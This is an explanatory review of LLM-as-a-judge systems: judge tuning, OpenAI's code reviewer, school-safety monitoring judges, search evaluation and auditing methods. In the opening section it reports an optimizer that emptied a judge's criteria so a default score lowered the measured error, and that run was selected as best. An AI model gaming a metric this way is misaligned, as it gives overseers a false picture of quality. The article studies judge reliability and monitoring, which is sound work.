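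Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 and often scored it too high. The judge gave a service that never released memory a 4 for robustness, while an expert gave it a 1. In another case, the judge identified the lines that silently discarded every error but called them "defensive", treating a fault as a strength.

In an early attempt, the optimizer replaced the judge's criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for every rating. Because the human scores were mostly near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system chose the empty instructions as the best version.

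The later rounds used 54 code repositories. The table shows how many ratings exactly matched the reference labels and the average error in points.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
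| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Before round 6, the judge gave its score first and then its reasons, so the reasons could not affect the score. Reversing the order was the only change that clearly helped. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points over round 5, the worst round, but the judge matched only three more labels than it had with the original instructions. Repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so the gain may well be real, but each round ran only once. The gain is consistent with a small test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 passed fewer wrong answers when it reasoned first.

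Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. Wahi acknowledges that a model labelled the other 39, after being tuned to come within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' scores. For those 39, the table therefore shows how closely one model agreed with another.

A version of the judge tuned on 15 repositories matched 80% of the human labels there, but only 51.9% of the labels on all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the tuning suited those 15 repositories but not the others. If those 15 were the ones the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the 39 that a model labeled. In that case, some of the drop could come from errors in the model's labels.

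### When a model's approval is only advice

Wahi's remedy is to let a model advise on changes to an agent's instructions without having the final say. Ordinary programs first check each proposed change, for example for commands to open files, and the model can't overrule their rejections. The model then reviews the change, and the system reruns the tests and undoes any change that lowers the score.

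In about fifty cycles, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of them, including one that cut an agent's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. In one cycle that Wahi measured, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens and running the tests took about 45 million, but the review could not replace the tests.

The tests can still depend on a judge. On the largest set, 100 contracts, a model decided whether each edit met a written requirement. The score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 contracts used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 that the optimizer never saw. These similar gains make memorisation unlikely, and Wahi takes them as evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases. However, wording that the judge favours would raise both scores equally.

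### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system. OpenAI trained a model to review proposed software changes and comment on faults. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, as well as OpenAI's own. The person who proposed each change decides what to do about the comments and can still overrule the judge.

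The developers chose to miss some faults in order to raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that often wastes their time. They wanted comments with a high expected value:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm loses another 20 minutes to wasted work and reduced trust. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 31% chance of being correct. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave some suspected faults unreported.

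When a judge's verdicts train the generator, Trębacz and colleagues instead want the judge to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. They also advise against using the same judge for both jobs, because a generator trained to pass its checks might write overly cautious code.

Earlier code reviewers usually saw only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. With only that context, GPT-5 found many serious faults but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. Reading the whole repository lets a reviewer see that a change breaks something elsewhere, and running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion.

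Even the experienced engineers who evaluated the comments found the task hard. Trębacz said in a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that it is difficult to tell whether a comment is right when someone else maintains the code. Even in familiar code, Trębacz sometimes thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

### Can a reviewer use less computation than the writer?

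Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation a reviewer model could use and counted how many known faults it found in OpenAI's code. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults using a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the change, partly because it needs to find only one fault to reject a change, while the writer has to search for a version that works. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

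Real faults in a large company's code, confirmed by the code's authors, provide the best evidence from a working system that judging can cost much less than generating. A developer with a fixed budget can reasonably spend most of it on writing code and still get a useful review.

Reducing the reviewer's budget was less attractive for code written by the generator, Codex, than for human code. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known faults in Codex's code at every budget, and its performance fell faster as the budget shrank. The known faults came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, so the test left out any fault that reviewer missed, and the new reviewer might well miss the same ones.

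The lower-compute judge here was also the same underlying model as the generator, with less time to reason. The result supports using a strong model for a short review, but it doesn't show that a small model would do as well, because a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a fault.

In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But developers can act on a needless comment or ignore a good one, and neither response rate accounts for faults the reviewer missed.

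### False alarms make developers choose lenient judges

In most laboratory tests of weak judges, the main problem was accepting wrong answers, but developers of a product that is usually right may notice false alarms first. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, for problems such as risks to student safety. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct.

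Even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful message. MagicSchool softened its criteria, picked a suitable model for each judge and flagged an output only if repeated runs all rejected it. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and 49% of flags were then correct.

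The judges still caught every example in a synthetic set of extreme failures. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but softer criteria and unanimous votes are most likely to let through borderline failures.

Netflix uses one model to write short explanations of why it recommends a film and a second model, the judge, to accept each one or give reasons for a revision, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's account. If there is doubt, the system discards the explanation, which does little harm because viewers can do without it. People regrade about 300 explanations a week. If 5% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, so it would reveal a sudden failure but could miss a slow decline.

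### Search systems with a judge inside

Researchers often use a model to judge how relevant search results are. Developers also put similar judges inside their search systems to choose which results to show. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this overlap makes the evaluation circular.

Suppose someone searches for how often two fridge alarms that share a battery fail together. One page assumes the alarms are independent, and another explains why they aren't. A judge that makes the same false assumption rates the first page higher. A search system that ranks pages with the same judge puts that page first and scores well, while a system that puts the better page first scores lower.

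Dietz accepts that adding a judge often improves search, as human assessors have confirmed. But researchers compared the evaluating judge with people on older systems that had no such judges, so its past agreement with people may not hold as systems with judges become common. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that model judges were significantly biased towards search systems that used language models to rank results.

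Even an unrelated judge can have what Dietz calls a "knowledge ceiling". If a judge lacks the knowledge to distinguish a better answer from a worse one, it may give both full marks, which makes the best systems hard to tell apart. Dorner and colleagues' theorem addresses a similar situation, in which the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates. Dietz presents no new experiment, but researchers could test the idea by checking whether a judge's scores bunch together on systems that people can still tell apart.

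Dietz recommends collecting new human judgments in every round of evaluation, along with reference material that a model couldn't have guessed. Such material is getting harder to produce as models improve.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published a method for checking model judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts: repeating the same judgment to see whether the score changes, comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge.

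The comparison with experts matters most for detecting a lenient judge. The judge in the opening example, which agreed with the ground truth on 90 of 100 answers but missed six of the eight errors, has a kappa of only about 0.24. Repeating judgments wouldn't reveal the problem, since a judge that accepts everything is perfectly consistent.

Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice a decline in quality without immediate human review. That works only if the judges don't share the error. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), an article from Amazon, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. A few human labels may help more than extra judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that a correction based on five labelled datasets halved the largest error of the best 14-model panel, to 1.2%.

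### What companies would need to measure

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer approved changes now need later bug fixes, but they have no control group. The generator, the developers' habits and the kind of work may have changed over the same period. OpenAI could switch the reviewer off for a random share of low-risk changes and compare how often faults appear later. Wahi also reports no comparison with a control optimizer, leaving that to a companion paper.

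Measuring false acceptances is harder because someone has to examine the answers the judge passed. If 2% of approved code changes contain a serious fault, experts must read about 1,000 of them to cover 20 faulty ones, and they will miss some of those faults. Planting known faults takes less work, but planted faults may be easier to find than a generator's own mistakes.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Netflix reported statistically significant differences but not how large they were. Wahi published an unusually detailed list of failures, but collected them while working on other goals, so the list doesn't show how common each one is. It also can't include failures no one noticed, such as a convincing wrong answer that both the judge and the human reviewers accepted.
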